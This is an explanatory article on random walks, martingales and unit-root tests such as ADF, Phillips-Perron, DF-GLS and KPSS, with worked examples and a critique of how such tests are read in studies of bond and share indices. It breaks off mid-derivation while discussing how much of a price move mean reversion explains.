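# Random-Walk and Unit-Root Tests on Asset Prices, and What They Imply for Short-Horizon Forecasting

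## What it means for a price to follow a random walk

A series follows a random walk if its next value is its present value, plus perhaps a small constant called the drift, plus a shock that past values do not help to predict. Economists have long used random walks to model daily movements in share prices, exchange rates and commodity prices. According to *Efficient Capital Markets* (Fama, 1970), the French mathematician Louis Bachelier stated and tested the idea in 1900, but other researchers then ignored his work for sixty years.

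"Unit root", "random walk" and "unpredictable" mean different things, but analysts often treat them as one idea. Before building a forecasting model, many analysts run a unit-root test on the price series, most often the Augmented Dickey-Fuller (ADF) test, which checks whether a series tends to move back towards a mean. If the test finds no such tendency, they often conclude that the price is a random walk and that nobody can forecast it.

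### Log prices and returns

Forecasters usually work with the logarithm of the price. If P(t) is the price at time t, the log price is p(t) = ln P(t), and the return is the change in log price from one period to the next, r(t) = p(t) − p(t−1). For small moves, the return is almost the same as the percentage change. A rise from 100 to 101 gives a return of 0.00995, or about 1%.

Log returns add up over time, but percentage changes do not. A share that goes from 100 to 110 and then to 99 has risen 10% and fallen 10%, which sums to zero although the holder has lost money. The two log returns, +9.5% and −10.5%, sum to about −1%, which is the actual loss. Fama gave another reason for using logs in a footnote. If returns have the same distribution every day, price changes in dollars cannot, because the same return moves a share at 200 by more dollars than a share at 20. In that case the log price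 follows a random walk and the price itself, strictly speaking, does not.

The forecast horizon is how far ahead a forecast looks. Short horizons run from seconds to about a month.

### How long a shock lasts

The simplest model that contains the random walk as a special case is the first-order autoregression:

x(t) = φ·x(t−1) + ε(t)

In the equation x(t) = φx(t−1) + ε(t), x might be the log price measured from some normal level, ε(t) is a shock with mean zero and variance σ², and φ is a fixed number. Repeatedly substituting the equation into itself gives x(t) as a weighted sum of current and past shocks, with weight 1 on today's shock, φ on yesterday's, φ² on the one before, and so on. A shock of size one therefore adds φ^h to the series h periods later.

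| Periods after the shock | φ = 1 | φ = 0.99 | φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 21 | 1 | 0.81 | under 0.001 |
| 69 | 1 | 0.50 | under 0.001 |
| 250 | 1 | 0.08 | under 0.001 |

With φ = 0.5, the shock has almost disappeared within a week of daily data. With φ = 0.99, it takes 69 trading days, or more than three months, to fade by half (its half-life), and about a twelfth of it remains after a year. With φ = 1, it never fades. From only a month of prices, it would be very hard to distinguish the last two cases.

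When |φ| < 1, the variance of x settles at σ²/(1 − φ²), which is 1.3σ² for φ = 0.5 and about 50σ² for φ = 0.99. When φ = 1, the variance after t periods is t·σ², so it grows for as long as the series runs. After 250 days, a random walk whose daily shocks have a standard deviation of 1% is typically about 16% from its starting point.

A series is stationary if it has a constant mean and variance and returns towards that mean. *Unit Roots, Structural Breaks and Trends* (Stock, 1994) gives the exact definition that most tests rely on, called covariance stationarity. It requires that neither the mean nor the covariance between values any given number of periods apart depends on the date. The autoregression is covariance stationary for φ = 0.5 and φ = 0.99 but not for φ = 1.

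The name "unit root" comes from algebra. The equation 1 − φz = 0 has the solution z = 1/φ, which equals one exactly when φ = 1. Models with more lags have a longer polynomial, and they have a unit root when z = 1 is a root of it. If a price has a unit root, part of every shock stays in its level permanently. Stock describes how to split such a series into a martingale, which contains the permanent part of the shocks, and a stationary series, which contains the part that fades. A unit root leaves the next change unpredictable from the past only when the stationary part is absent. Econometricians call a φ slightly below one, such as 0.99, a near-unit root.

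### Martingales, and three strengths of random walk

A martingale is a series whose expected next value, given all the information available now, is its present value: E[x(t+1) | information at t] = x(t). The definition concerns the average and nothing else. The size of tomorrow's move may be quite predictable, and a market can be plainly nervous or plainly calm, as long as rises and falls balance out in expectation. (If the log price is exactly a martingale, the price itself is expected to rise very slightly, because the exponential function is curved. For daily shocks of 1% the difference is about 0.005% a day, and forecasters ignore it.)

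"Random walk" has no such single definition. Zivot (2011), in *Return Predictability*, a set of lecture slides, starts from p(t) = μ + p(t−1) + ε(t), where μ is the drift, and separates three versions by what they assume about the shocks:

- RW1: the shocks are independent of one another and all have the same distribution. Zivot's comment on this version is that it is "not realistic".
- RW2: the shocks are independent, but their variance may change over time.
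- RW3: the shocks are merely uncorrelated. A large move today may make a large move tomorrow more likely.

RW1 is the strictest version of the random walk. Even under RW1, Fama pointed out, past returns are the best available evidence on the distribution of future returns, though their order carries no information. In *Random Walks in Stock Market Prices*, he described a series of independent price changes as having no memory, and added that real price changes may depend slightly on one another.

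RW1 implies RW2, which implies that the log price, minus its drift, is a martingale. A martingale whose shocks have finite variance satisfies RW3. None of these implications holds in reverse. Suppose the sign of each day's return is set by a coin toss and its size depends on the previous day's volatility. The price is a martingale, but its shocks are not independent, so RW2 fails. Or suppose each day's shock is a coin toss worth +1 or −1, plus half the product of the two previous tosses. No single past return is correlated with the next one, so RW3 holds, but the product of the last two tosses can be used to forecast tomorrow's return, so the price is not a martingale.

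Most tests on returns look for correlation, so they test RW3. Hong, Linton and Zhang (2015) point out in *An investigation into multivariate variance ratio statistics* that rejecting RW3 also rejects the martingale hypothesis, but failing to reject RW3 does not establish that the price is a martingale.

Whether a price follows a random walk also depends on which assets' past returns count as information. Hong and colleagues describe two assets whose returns are each independent over time, where the first asset repeats the second's return one period late. A test on either price alone finds a random walk, but a trader who watches both knows the first asset's next return.

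### Why economists expected unpredictable returns

In the 1950s and early 1960s, researchers found that share prices looked very much like random walks. According to Fama, economists then felt obliged to explain the finding. He described the literature of those years as "empirical results in search of a rigorous theory".

The informal explanation is competition. Traders who see a sign that a price will rise buy at once, and Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* describes how their buying bids the price up until it fully reflects the signal. Only news can then move the price, and news is by definition unexpected. Paul Samuelson's *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (1965, reprinted 2015) turned this into a theorem, deriving price changes that are uncorrelated with earlier ones.

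Zivot's slides give a two-line argument that the expected price change is zero. Let V be an asset's eventual worth, and suppose that each day's price is the best estimate of V from that day's information. Today's best guess of tomorrow's estimate must be today's estimate, because today's estimate already reflects anything that would predictably change it. For example, suppose a contract pays 100 if a drug wins approval, the chance of approval is 60%, and the price is 60. If a trial result due tomorrow is equally likely to move the chance to 80% or 40%, the price will move to 80 or 40, but the expected change is zero.

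Fama called a market efficient when prices "fully reflect" available information, and sorted tests by the information they use. Weak-form tests use only past prices, semi-strong tests add other public information, and strong-form tests add what only insiders know. Fama also saw that this definition is too general to test without a model of the return investors should expect. The random walk is one such model among several. A looser one is the submartingale, in which the price is expected to stay level or rise. If a share's price follows a submartingale, no rule that uses the same information to switch between holding the share, shorting it and holding cash can have a higher expected profit than simply holding the share.

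### Efficient prices that are not martingales

The theorem implicitly assumes that investors care only about expected gains. LeRoy (1990), in *Capital Market Efficiency*, derives the standard model from perfect markets and risk-neutral investors. In this model, the expected return from price growth and dividends together is constant. This holds even when dividends are predictable, because if everyone expects dividends to rise, the price is already high, and investors earn no extra return when the rise comes.

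Once investors dislike risk, or would rather smooth their spending over time, even the constant expected return goes. Lucas (1978), in *Asset Prices in an Exchange Economy*, modelled an economy of identical, fully informed consumers who own shares in productive units. Output varies at random and nobody can store it. The share price must satisfy

U′(c(t))·P(t) = β·E[U′(c(t+1))·(P(t+1) + d(t+1))]

where c is consumption, d the dividend, β a discount on the future, and U′(c) the value to a consumer of a little more consumption. So the martingale in this economy is built from prices weighted by U′, with corrections for dividends and discounting. The raw price is not one.

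Lucas worked through the case where each period's output is independent of the last. After a good harvest, say, consumers want to save part of the windfall, and they can do so only by buying shares. The number of shares is fixed, so their buying only raises the price. A good harvest doesn't make the next one any more likely to be good, so the price is expected to fall back. Consumers expect this too, but they don't sell, because the proceeds would only buy more consumption when they already have plenty. The price is therefore stationary, with no unit root, even though the market uses all available information.

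Lucas credited Stephen LeRoy with reaching the same conclusion earlier, in 1973, and held that martingale tests "do not in themselves shed light" on market efficiency. Lo and MacKinlay's *Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks* (1988) rejected the random walk for weekly US stock returns from 1962 to 1985, but that result alone did not show whether the market was inefficient or investors' required returns were shifting. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to the 2013 economics prize, *Understanding Asset Prices*, explains that a test of whether deviations from expected returns are random needs a model of the expected returns, and a rejection may mean only that the model is wrong.

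Sims (1980), in *Martingale-Like Behavior of Prices*, proved that competitive prices should be nearly martingales over short intervals even when investors dislike risk. As the interval shrinks, the variance of the unpredictable part of a price change falls in proportion to the interval's length, while the variance of the predictable part falls in proportion to the length squared. If the predictable part made up 10% of the variance of yearly changes, it would therefore make up about 0.04% of the variance of daily changes. The proof assumes there are no trading costs, sticky prices or monopoly power, so a sizeable predictable component at short horizons points to one of those, or to a market that works badly. Sims also warned that a martingale's good fit to daily data does not justify imposing one on a forecast several years ahead.

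### The no-change forecast

If a price is a martingale, its current value is the best forecast of its value at any horizon, meaning that it has the smallest expected squared error of any forecast made from the same information. Forecasters call this the no-change, naive or random-walk forecast. It also requires no estimated coefficients, so it has no estimation error. These two properties make it the natural benchmark for every other model.

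If a random walk has drift, the forecast must be adjusted by the drift times the number of periods ahead. This adjustment is small over short horizons. A share index that grows 8% a year gains about 0.03% on an average trading day, while its ordinary daily movement may be around 1%. The forecast alone doesn't show how far the price is likely to stray from it. If shocks are uncorrelated and have constant variance, the typical error grows with the square root of the horizon, so it doubles when the horizon is four times as long.

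### Null hypothesis, p-value, size and power

Suppose someone suspects that a coin is biased, tosses it 20 times and gets 14 heads. The null hypothesis is the claim we keep unless there is strong evidence against it, in this case that the coin is fair. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed, not the probability that the coin is fair. Counting 14 tails as equally lopsided, the p-value here is about 12%, which most people would not treat as strong evidence that the coin is biased.

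Suppose we decide, before tossing a coin 20 times, to call it biased if either side comes up at least 15 times. We would wrongly call a fair coin biased 4.1% of the time. That false alarm rate is the test's size, and testers usually aim for 5%. Power is the rate at which the test rejects a false null hypothesis, and it depends on how far the truth is from the null. The test has 99% power against a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, but only 13% against one that lands heads 60% of the time. With 200 tosses and a similar size, power against the 60% coin rises to about 79%.

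The null hypothesis of the ADF test is that the series has a unit root (φ = 1). If φ is 0.99, the null is false, but only slightly. A failure to reject may therefore mean either that the series has a unit root or that the sample is too short to show that it doesn't.

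## How the Augmented Dickey-Fuller test works

The ADF test takes its name from David Dickey and Wayne Fuller, who published the original version in 1979. They started from the autoregression x(t) = φ·x(t−1) + ε(t) and subtracted x(t−1) from both sides:

Δx(t) = γ·x(t−1) + ε(t), where γ = φ − 1

Δx(t) is the change in x from one period to the next. If x is a log price, Δx is the return, so the equation relates today's return to yesterday's price level. If φ = 0.99, then γ = −0.01, and a price 10% above its normal level should fall by about 0.1% the next day. With a unit root, γ is zero and the level does not affect the next change.

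### The test statistic

An analyst estimates γ by least squares, which picks the value that makes the sum of squared errors as small as possible:

γ̂ = Σ x(t−1)·Δx(t) / Σ x(t−1)²

The t-statistic, γ̂ divided by its standard error, measures how far the estimate lies from zero relative to its typical sampling error. Only a large negative value is evidence against a unit root, because a positive γ would mean the series diverges from its mean.

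In the made-up series 2, 1, 2, 0, −1, 1, the five changes are −1, 1, −2, −1 and 2, and the levels just before them are 2, 1, 2, 0 and −1. The products of each change and the level before it add up to −7, and the squares of those levels add up to 10. γ̂ is therefore −0.7, so the series appears to close 70% of its gap from zero each period. The standard error is 0.39 and the t-statistic is −1.79.

*Research Methods in Financial Econometrics*, a set of lecture slides (Taylor, 2023), gives −1.95 as the 5% cut-off for this regression in large samples, so a statistic of −1.79 does not reject the unit root. It would be a rejection under the normal table, where the cut-off is −1.65. An analyst who used the normal table on long random walks would reject the unit root in nearly 10% of them instead of 5%. The six values in this example are far too few for a real test.

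### Why the t-statistic does not follow the usual distribution

In an ordinary regression, the sum of squares in the denominator, divided by the number of observations, converges to a constant as the sample grows, and the t-statistic becomes approximately normal. With a unit root, this average does not converge, because the variance of a random walk keeps growing and the sum depends on the particular path the series took. Sørensen (2019) adds in *Econometrics II* that the denominator is strongly correlated with the numerator.

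A piece of algebra that Stock uses shows what this does to the estimate. Squaring x(t) = x(t−1) + Δx(t) and adding up over the sample gives

Σ x(t−1)·Δx(t) = ½·[x(T)² − x(0)² − Σ Δx(t)²]

For a random walk that starts at zero and has shocks of variance σ², the sum of squared changes over T steps is close to Tσ². The numerator of γ̂ is therefore positive only if the walk ends more than σ√T from its start. That distance is one standard deviation of the endpoint, so this happens about 32% of the time. The other 68% of random walks produce a negative γ̂, which looks like mean reversion.

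The denominator then stretches the distribution to the left. A walk that ends far from its start has usually spent a lot of time far away, so its sum of squared levels is large, which shrinks the positive estimates. The sum is small for a walk that stays near zero, which magnifies the negative estimates.

In long samples, the t-statistic tends to ½·(B(1)² − 1) / √(∫B(r)²dr), where B is Brownian motion, the continuous-time limit of a random walk, and the integral runs from 0 to 1. There is no simple formula for the probabilities of this ratio, so the tables of critical values come from simulation. Sørensen notes that Dickey produced the early tables for a doctoral thesis. A computer generates a random walk, runs the regression, records the t-statistic, and repeats this many thousands of times. The value with 5% of the results below it is the 5% critical value. In *Numerical Distribution Functions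 For Unit Root And Cointegration Tests*, MacKinnon fitted equations to simulations of this type and released a program that calculates critical values and p-values for any sample size.

### Adding a constant and a trend

The regression so far assumes that the series returns to zero. A log price doesn't do that, so analysts normally add a constant, which lets the data determine the mean. They may also add a time trend, which lets the mean rise or fall along a straight line:

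Δx(t) = α + β·t + γ·x(t−1) + ε(t)

Adding a constant to the regression, and then a trend, moves the test statistic's distribution under the unit-root null further left. With a constant, the regression measures the gap from a mean estimated from the same sample. Any points after the sample's highest point are lower, so even a random walk seems to come back from its extremes. A fitted trend follows the path more closely than a mean does, which makes the apparent reversion stronger.

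The table lists the large-sample critical values from Taylor's slides. The last column, from Stock, gives the range that contains the middle 90% of the distribution of T·γ̂ when the series is a random walk, where T is the number of observations.

| Terms in the regression | 5% critical value | 1% critical value | T·γ̂ for a random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.95 | −2.58 | −8.1 to 1.28 |
| Constant | −2.86 | −3.43 | −14.1 to −0.13 |
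| Constant and trend | −3.41 | −3.96 | −21.8 to −2.66 |

The critical values change little with the sample size. *Applied Econometric Time Series* (Enders, 2015) lists −1.95, −2.89 and −3.45 for about 100 observations.

The last column also shows that estimates of φ can be misleading. With a constant in the regression, more than 95% of random walks give an estimate below one. In a year of daily data (T = 250), one random walk in 20 gives an estimate below 1 − 14.1/250 = 0.944, which corresponds to a half-life of 12 trading days or less. Anyone who fits an autoregression to a price and trades on the resulting half-life should expect to see such numbers even when there is no mean reversion. Adding a trend to the regression increases the bias. For 100 observations of a random walk, Stock gives an average estimate of 0.898, which would imply a half-life of six or seven periods. The bias is inversely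 proportional to the sample size, so with 1,000 observations the average would be about 0.99.

Including the trend and leaving it out both have drawbacks. Suppose a series returns to a rising line and the analyst includes only a constant. The level keeps climbing and the changes stay positive on average, so high values don't precede falls, and the regression shows no pull towards a mean. Taylor shows that in this case the probability of rejecting the unit root goes to zero as the sample grows, even though the series has no unit root. Including a trend that isn't there reduces the test's power, because the statistic has to fall below −3.41 rather than −2.86.

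In a long enough sample, the slope from regressing a random walk on time nearly always looks significant, even when the walk has no drift. An analyst who included a trend in the test whenever this slope was significant would therefore nearly always include one. Taylor prefers to run the test both with and without a trend and reject the unit root if either statistic passes its critical value. Having two chances to reject raises the false alarm rate above 5% unless the analyst makes the critical values a little stricter.

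The choice between including only a constant and adding a trend should depend on what mean reversion would look like for the asset. A share index that grows by several percent a year could only revert to a growing level, so its regression needs a trend. For an exchange rate between two countries with similar inflation, a constant is usually enough.

### Adding lagged changes

The tables assume that the shocks are uncorrelated. Real price changes often have some short-lived correlation, and the "augmented" in the test's name refers to the repair, which is to add past changes to the regression. Enders derives the new form by adding and subtracting terms. With two lags,

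x(t) = a₁·x(t−1) + a₂·x(t−2) + ε(t)

becomes

Δx(t) = (a₁ + a₂ − 1)·x(t−1) − a₂·Δx(t−1) + ε(t)

So γ is now the sum of the autoregressive coefficients minus one. If a₁ = 1.2 and a₂ = −0.25, γ is −0.05 and the coefficient on the lagged change is 0.25. An analyst who left out the lagged change would push its effect into the error term, where it would distort the estimate of γ. With p lagged changes the regression is

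Δx(t) = α + β·t + γ·x(t−1) + δ₁·Δx(t−1) + … + δₚ·Δx(t−p) + ε(t)

In large samples, the critical values for the t-statistic on γ do not depend on the number of lagged changes in the regression. Sørensen points out that this is the t-statistic's advantage over T·γ̂, whose distribution depends on the short-run correlation.

Some patterns need more lags than any regression can hold. Suppose each shock partly reverses in the next period, so that Δx(t) = e(t) − 0.8·e(t−1), where the e's are uncorrelated. Econometricians call this a moving average with a coefficient of −0.8. Written in terms of past changes, it becomes

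Δx(t) = −0.8·Δx(t−1) − 0.64·Δx(t−2) − 0.51·Δx(t−3) − … + e(t)

which never ends. Said and Dickey proved in 1984 that a regression with a limited number of lags still works if that number grows with the sample, though more slowly than its cube root. Their theorem fixes a rate of growth, and an analyst with 500 observations still has to decide whether to use two lags or twelve.

The number of lagged changes matters a great deal when shocks reverse. Ng and Perron (2001), in *Lag Length Selection and the Construction of Unit Root Tests*, simulated unit-root series of 250 observations with a moving-average coefficient of −0.8 and applied a test closely related to the ADF test at the 5% level. With no lagged changes, the test wrongly rejected the unit root 98.5% of the time. This rate fell to 33% with four lagged changes and 10% with ten. When the changes in the series were uncorrelated, the rate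 stayed between 5% and 6% regardless of the number of lags.

Including too many lags also makes the test less likely to detect mean reversion, because every extra coefficient uses up information. Elliott, Rothenberg and Stock (1996), in *Efficient Tests for an Autoregressive Unit Root*, simulated series of 100 observations with φ = 0.9 and uncorrelated shocks. A variant of the ADF test detected the mean reversion 60% of the time when a data-based rule chose the number of lags, from three to eight, and 45% of the time when the test always used eight.

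Analysts choose the number of lags in several ways. In the sequential method, they start with a generous maximum and drop the longest lag if its coefficient is insignificant, then repeat until the longest remaining lag is significant. Ordinary t-tables are valid for this purpose, because the lagged changes themselves have no unit root. Information criteria trade fit against the number of coefficients. The Akaike criterion (AIC) picks the k that minimises

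ln σ̂²(k) + 2k/T

where σ̂²(k) is the error variance with k lags. The Bayesian criterion (BIC) replaces 2k/T with k·ln(T)/T. In a sample of 2,000, an extra lag has to cut the error variance by about 0.1% to be worth including under the AIC, and by about 0.4% under the BIC.

Statisticians designed both criteria for stationary series, and Ng and Perron show that they pick too few lags when shocks reverse. Leaving out one distant lag barely worsens the fit, but the omissions together produce a large spurious γ̂. Their modified AIC (MAIC) therefore adds a penalty for it:

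ln σ̂²(k) + 2·[τ(k) + k]/(T − k_max), with τ(k) = γ̂(k)²·Σ x(t−1)² / σ̂²(k)

Here k_max is the largest number of lags the analyst considers. If a short lag length yields a γ̂ far from zero, τ(k) is large, which shifts the criterion toward longer ones. In their simulations with a moving-average coefficient of −0.8, 250 observations and a trend, the best number of lags was ten. The BIC usually gave three, and the MAIC gave a median of eight.

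### A worked example: the US aggregate bond index

*Deep Learning Forecasting of the U.S. Aggregate Bond Index* (Verma, General and Ndzonde Fonkou, 2026) tests a broad index of US bonds for a unit root before training neural networks to forecast it. The data are 2,000 daily values from March 2018 to February 2026, ranging from about 83 to 102. The paper tests the index itself rather than its logarithm, which should make little difference over such a narrow range. The regressions include seven lagged changes, which leaves 1,992 usable observations.

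| Regression | ADF statistic | 5% critical value | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −1.37 | −2.86 | 0.596 |
| Constant and trend | −1.38 | −3.41 | 0.867 |

Neither statistic is close to its critical value, so the test does not reject a unit root in either case. The p-value of 0.596 means that a series with a unit root would produce a statistic of −1.37 or lower about 60% of the time. The normal table would wrongly give 8.5%. Adding a trend barely changes the statistic but raises the p-value to 0.867, because the statistic's distribution under a unit root then lies further left.

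In these eight years of data, the index shows no pull towards a fixed level or a straight-line trend that is strong enough to distinguish from the chance movements of a random walk. This result does not establish that the index has a unit root.

Verma and colleagues go further and write that the tests "strongly support" treating the index as a unit-root series. They cite its autocorrelations as additional evidence. The index's correlation with its own past values is 0.998 at one day, 0.963 at 21 days and 0.874 at 63 days. But a stationary autoregression with φ = 0.998 would have autocorrelations of 0.998, 0.959 and 0.882 at the same lags. So up to a quarter of a year, slow mean reversion would produce nearly the same pattern that they take as a hallmark of a unit root.

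The test could easily miss mean reversion of this kind. Power calculations by Elliott and colleagues imply that, if the series starts near its mean, an ADF test with a constant and 1,992 observations has only an even chance of rejecting a unit root when φ is about 0.993. That value corresponds to a half-life of roughly 100 trading days, or five months, which might well matter to a forecaster.

Adding a trend didn't change the ADF result for the bond index, but it did for a transformed version of the same series. Verma and colleagues wanted to remove as little of the index's long memory as possible, so they used fractional differencing, which subtracts a slowly fading weighted sum of past values. Each transformed value is today's index minus 0.4 times yesterday's, minus 0.12 times the day before's, minus 0.064 times the one before that, and so on. With a constant, the ADF statistic on this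 series is −3.338, well below the critical value of −2.863, so the test rejects the unit root (p = 0.013). With a constant and trend, the statistic is −3.327, which falls short of the critical value of −3.413 (p = 0.062). The statistics differ by only about 0.01, and the result changes because the critical value is different. The rejection also isn't independent evidence, because Verma and colleagues chose the amount of differencing by looking for the point where the ADF test starts to reject.

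They also ran the test on the index's daily log returns and obtained −17.8, which strongly rejects a unit root in the returns, though few people would have suspected one. The result doesn't establish their conclusion that the returns are stationary in every respect, because the ADF test does not check whether the variance is constant. Their chart of returns shows a quiet stretch in 2018 and 2019 and a much more volatile one in 2022 and 2023.

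### The Phillips-Perron test

Peter Phillips and Pierre Perron kept the simple regression without lagged changes and corrected the t-statistic afterwards. Their correction compares two variances of the shocks. The short-run variance is the ordinary variance of a single shock. The long-run variance also counts the correlations between shocks at different times:

ω² = σ² + 2·(sum of the covariances between a shock and each earlier shock)

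If the shocks are uncorrelated, σ and ω are equal and the correction disappears. Otherwise, the formula rescales the t-statistic by σ/ω and then shifts it, so that the Dickey-Fuller critical values apply again in large samples. Instead of choosing a number of lagged changes, the analyst has to choose how many covariances to include in ω², which is much the same problem.

The Phillips-Perron correction works badly when shocks reverse. With a moving-average coefficient of −0.8 and an underlying variance of 1, the short-run variance is 1.64 and the long-run variance is only 0.04, so small errors in estimating the long-run variance have large effects. In Ng and Perron's simulations with 250 observations, a version of the Phillips-Perron test wrongly rejected a unit root more than half the time at every number of lags from zero to ten. They also tried modified versions called M tests, which combine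 the same quantities differently. With eight lags, one of these wrongly rejected 5.5% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

### The DF-GLS test

Elliott and colleagues designed the DF-GLS test to reduce the loss of power that comes from estimating the mean. The ordinary ADF test in effect measures gaps from the sample average, which is a poor guide to the normal level of a series that wanders widely. DF-GLS instead estimates that level by generalised least squares (GLS), which accounts for the strong correlation between neighbouring values.

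The analyst first fixes a trial value of φ slightly below one. With a constant, this value is 1 − 7/T, or 0.972 for T = 250 observations. The analyst then replaces each value after the first with x(t) − 0.972·x(t−1), transforms the constant in the same way, and estimates the level from the transformed data. Next, the analyst subtracts the estimated level from the original series and runs the ADF regression on the result without a constant. With a trend, the trial value is 1 − 13.5/T and the analyst subtracts an estimated line instead of a level.

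With 250 observations, this estimate of the level puts about 81% of the weight on the first observation, 2% on the last, and the remainder on the 248 in between. This unusual weighting makes sense for a near-random walk, because only the early values, before many shocks have accumulated, contain much information about where the series started.

In large samples, the efficient test's critical value returns to −1.95 with a constant and is −2.89 with a trend. Elliott and colleagues found that using the ordinary ADF test instead is like discarding almost half the observations with a constant, and about a fifth with a trend. For the bond index's sample size, switching to the efficient test with a constant raises the half-life that the test has an even chance of detecting from about 100 trading days to nearly 200.

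The DF-GLS test's gain in power over the ordinary ADF test depends on the first observation. If the sample begins when the series is far from its mean, for example just after a crash, DF-GLS subtracts the wrong level, and Taylor notes that the ordinary ADF test can then be more powerful. This matters when an analyst chooses to start a sample at a dramatic event.

### The KPSS test and its reversed null

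All the tests so far take a unit root as the null hypothesis. *Testing the Null Hypothesis of Stationarity* (Kwiatkowski, Phillips and Schmidt, 1991) instead makes stationarity the null. The final version of the test, written with Yongcheol Shin, is known as KPSS. It treats a series as the sum of a constant (or a trend), a random walk and a stationary error. Under the null, the random walk's shocks have zero variance, so the series is stationary around the constant or trend.

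To calculate the statistic, the analyst subtracts the mean or the fitted trend, and then adds up the residuals one by one to form running totals S(1), S(2) and so on:

KPSS = Σ S(t)² / (T²·ω̂²)

where ω̂² is an estimate of the long-run variance. Residuals of a stationary series switch sign often, so the running totals stay small. With a random walk, long runs of residuals share a sign and the totals build up. Four residuals of 1, −1, 1 and −1 have running totals of 1, 0, 1 and 0, whose squares add up to 2. The same four numbers in the order 1, 1, −1, −1 have totals of 1, 2, 1 and 0, and the squares add up to 6. Large values count against stationarity, and the 5% critical values are 0.463 with a constant and 0.146 with a trend.

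Analysts often run the KPSS test next to a unit-root test. Amano and van Norden (1992), in *Unit-Root Tests and the Burden of Proof*, simulated the combination and found that it may lead to fewer wrong conclusions than a unit-root test alone. There are four possible outcomes:

| ADF test | KPSS test | Reasonable reading |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects a unit root | Does not reject stationarity | The series probably reverts to a mean |
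| Does not reject | Rejects stationarity | The series has a unit root or something very close to one |
| Does not reject | Does not reject | The sample cannot settle the question |
| Rejects a unit root | Rejects stationarity | Neither model fits, perhaps because the mean jumped partway through |

Verma and colleagues would have needed the kind of result in the second row to support their claim about the bond index. Even that wouldn't have excluded φ = 0.998. Over a few years, a series with that φ also builds up large running totals, so the KPSS test often wrongly rejects stationarity.

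### Right-tailed tests for explosive prices

If φ is greater than one, deviations grow instead of fading. With φ = 1.02 in monthly data, a price that is 10% too high becomes 20% too high in about three years. Some economists model bubbles this way, since buyers who expect a price to keep rising may pay more than the asset is worth. An analyst can test for explosive growth by running the same ADF regression and checking the upper end of the distribution instead of the lower. The distribution lies far to the left, so the 5% cut-off for the regression with a constant is about −0.08. Even a statistic of zero would therefore be evidence of explosive growth. The bond index's statistic of −1.37 is below the cut-off, so it shows no sign of explosive growth.

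A single test on the whole sample tends to miss bubbles that burst, because a rise and a crash together look like a departure from the mean and a return to it. Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu published a method that addresses this in 2015. For each date, they run the regression on many windows of data that end on that date and start at different points, and they keep the largest t-statistic. They date the start of an explosive episode to when this maximum rises above its critical value, and the end to when it falls back below. The critical values also come from simulated random walks, but they are higher than those for a single test because the largest of many statistics tends to be higher than any one of them.

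Phillips, Shi and Yu applied the method to the monthly price-dividend ratio of the S&P 500 and its predecessors from 1871 to 2010. Using the ratio distinguishes price rises that dividends justify from those they don't. The method detected the run-ups to the crashes of 1929 and October 1987, and the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. A window must contain some months of accelerating prices before its statistic passes the critical value, so the signal comes after an episode has begun. It also doesn't indicate when the crash will come.

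## What a unit root does and does not say about the next price move

Some analysts conclude from an ADF test that nobody can forecast a price. They reason that because the test does not reject a unit root, the price is a random walk, so its returns are unpredictable and no forecasting model can do better than today's price.

Osabuohien-Irabor (2020), in *Unit root tests in the presence of structural breaks*, tested weekly share indices from 14 African countries, most of them running from May 2009 to April 2020. The ADF test on log prices pointed to mean reversion only in Botswana. Tests that allow for sudden breaks in the level or trend also pointed to it in Senegal. Osabuohien-Irabor classed the other 12 indices as random walks and concluded that investors "cannot rely on past information and behavior to predict stock market movements", but also acknowledged that failing to reject a unit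 root is not evidence against mean reversion.

Its literature review also cites Smith, Jefferis and Ryoo, who tested eight African markets in 2002 and rejected the random walk in seven because returns were autocorrelated. Five of those seven (Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco and Nigeria) are among the 12 markets that Osabuohien-Irabor classified as random walks. The markets may have changed between the two periods, but both findings could hold in the same data, because a price with a unit root can have autocorrelated returns.

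*Random walks and market efficiency in Chinese and Indian equity markets* (2017) treats a unit-root test on share prices as "also a test of the weak-form market efficiency". *Identifying the Hidden Nexus between Benford Law Establishment in Stock Market* (2025) rejects a unit root at the 5% level and concludes that "the stock prices do not comply with the EMH" (the efficient market hypothesis). Lucas's economy is a counterexample to that inference, because its price is stationary even though the market uses all available information.

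### A unit root is not the same as a random walk

The ADF test's null hypothesis includes many processes that are not random walks. Paparoditis and Politis (2013), in *The Asymptotic Size and Power of the Augmented Dickey-Fuller Test*, proved that the test's usual large-sample distribution holds for almost any short-run pattern in the changes. Their main condition is a strictly positive spectral density, which means that cycles of every length contribute something to the variance of the changes. Returns may therefore be strongly autocorrelated, and a 5% test on a long sample will still correctly fail to reject the unit root about 95% of the time.

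As with the bond index, failing to reject also does not show that there is a unit root. Trencseni (2025), in the programming tutorial *Random Walks and the Dickey-Fuller Test*, states the null hypothesis as "the series has a unit root, it is a random walk". One of its simulated series is a straight line rising by 0.05 per step, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The Dickey-Fuller statistic, from a regression without a constant or trend, is 0.289, and the program prints "Likely random walk, not mean-reverting". Trencseni notes that the series isn't a random walk. It is easy to forecast, because the best forecast of the next value is the next point on the line, wherever the present value lies. This forecast accounts for half the variance of the next change.

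Another of Trencseni's series is a sine wave that repeats every 50 steps, so anyone can calculate its next value exactly. Its test statistic is −1.98, just below the cut-off of −1.94 for a regression without a constant. Adding a constant would barely change the statistic, because the wave averages zero, but it would move the cut-off to −2.86, and the program would label this predictable series a likely random walk.

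### How much of the next move mean reversion explains

Now suppose that the test is right to reject, and the log price does return to a mean. The forecaster's gain depends on how fast it returns and how far ahead the forecast looks. Let x(t), the log price measured from its mean, follow a first-order autoregression with φ between zero and one. After h steps a share φ^h of today's gap remains, so

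x(t+h) = φ^h·x(t) + u

where u combines the shocks that have yet to arrive. Subtracting x(t) from both sides gives the change over h steps:

x(t+h) − x(t) = −(1 − φ^h)·x(t) + u

Nothing known at time t helps to predict u, so the best forecast of the change is −(1 − φ^h)·x(t). If V is the variance of x, this forecast has variance (1 − φ^h)²·V. The change is the difference between two values that each have variance V and whose covariance is φ^h·V, so its own variance is 2·(1 − φ^h)·V. Dividing one by the other gives the share of variance explained:

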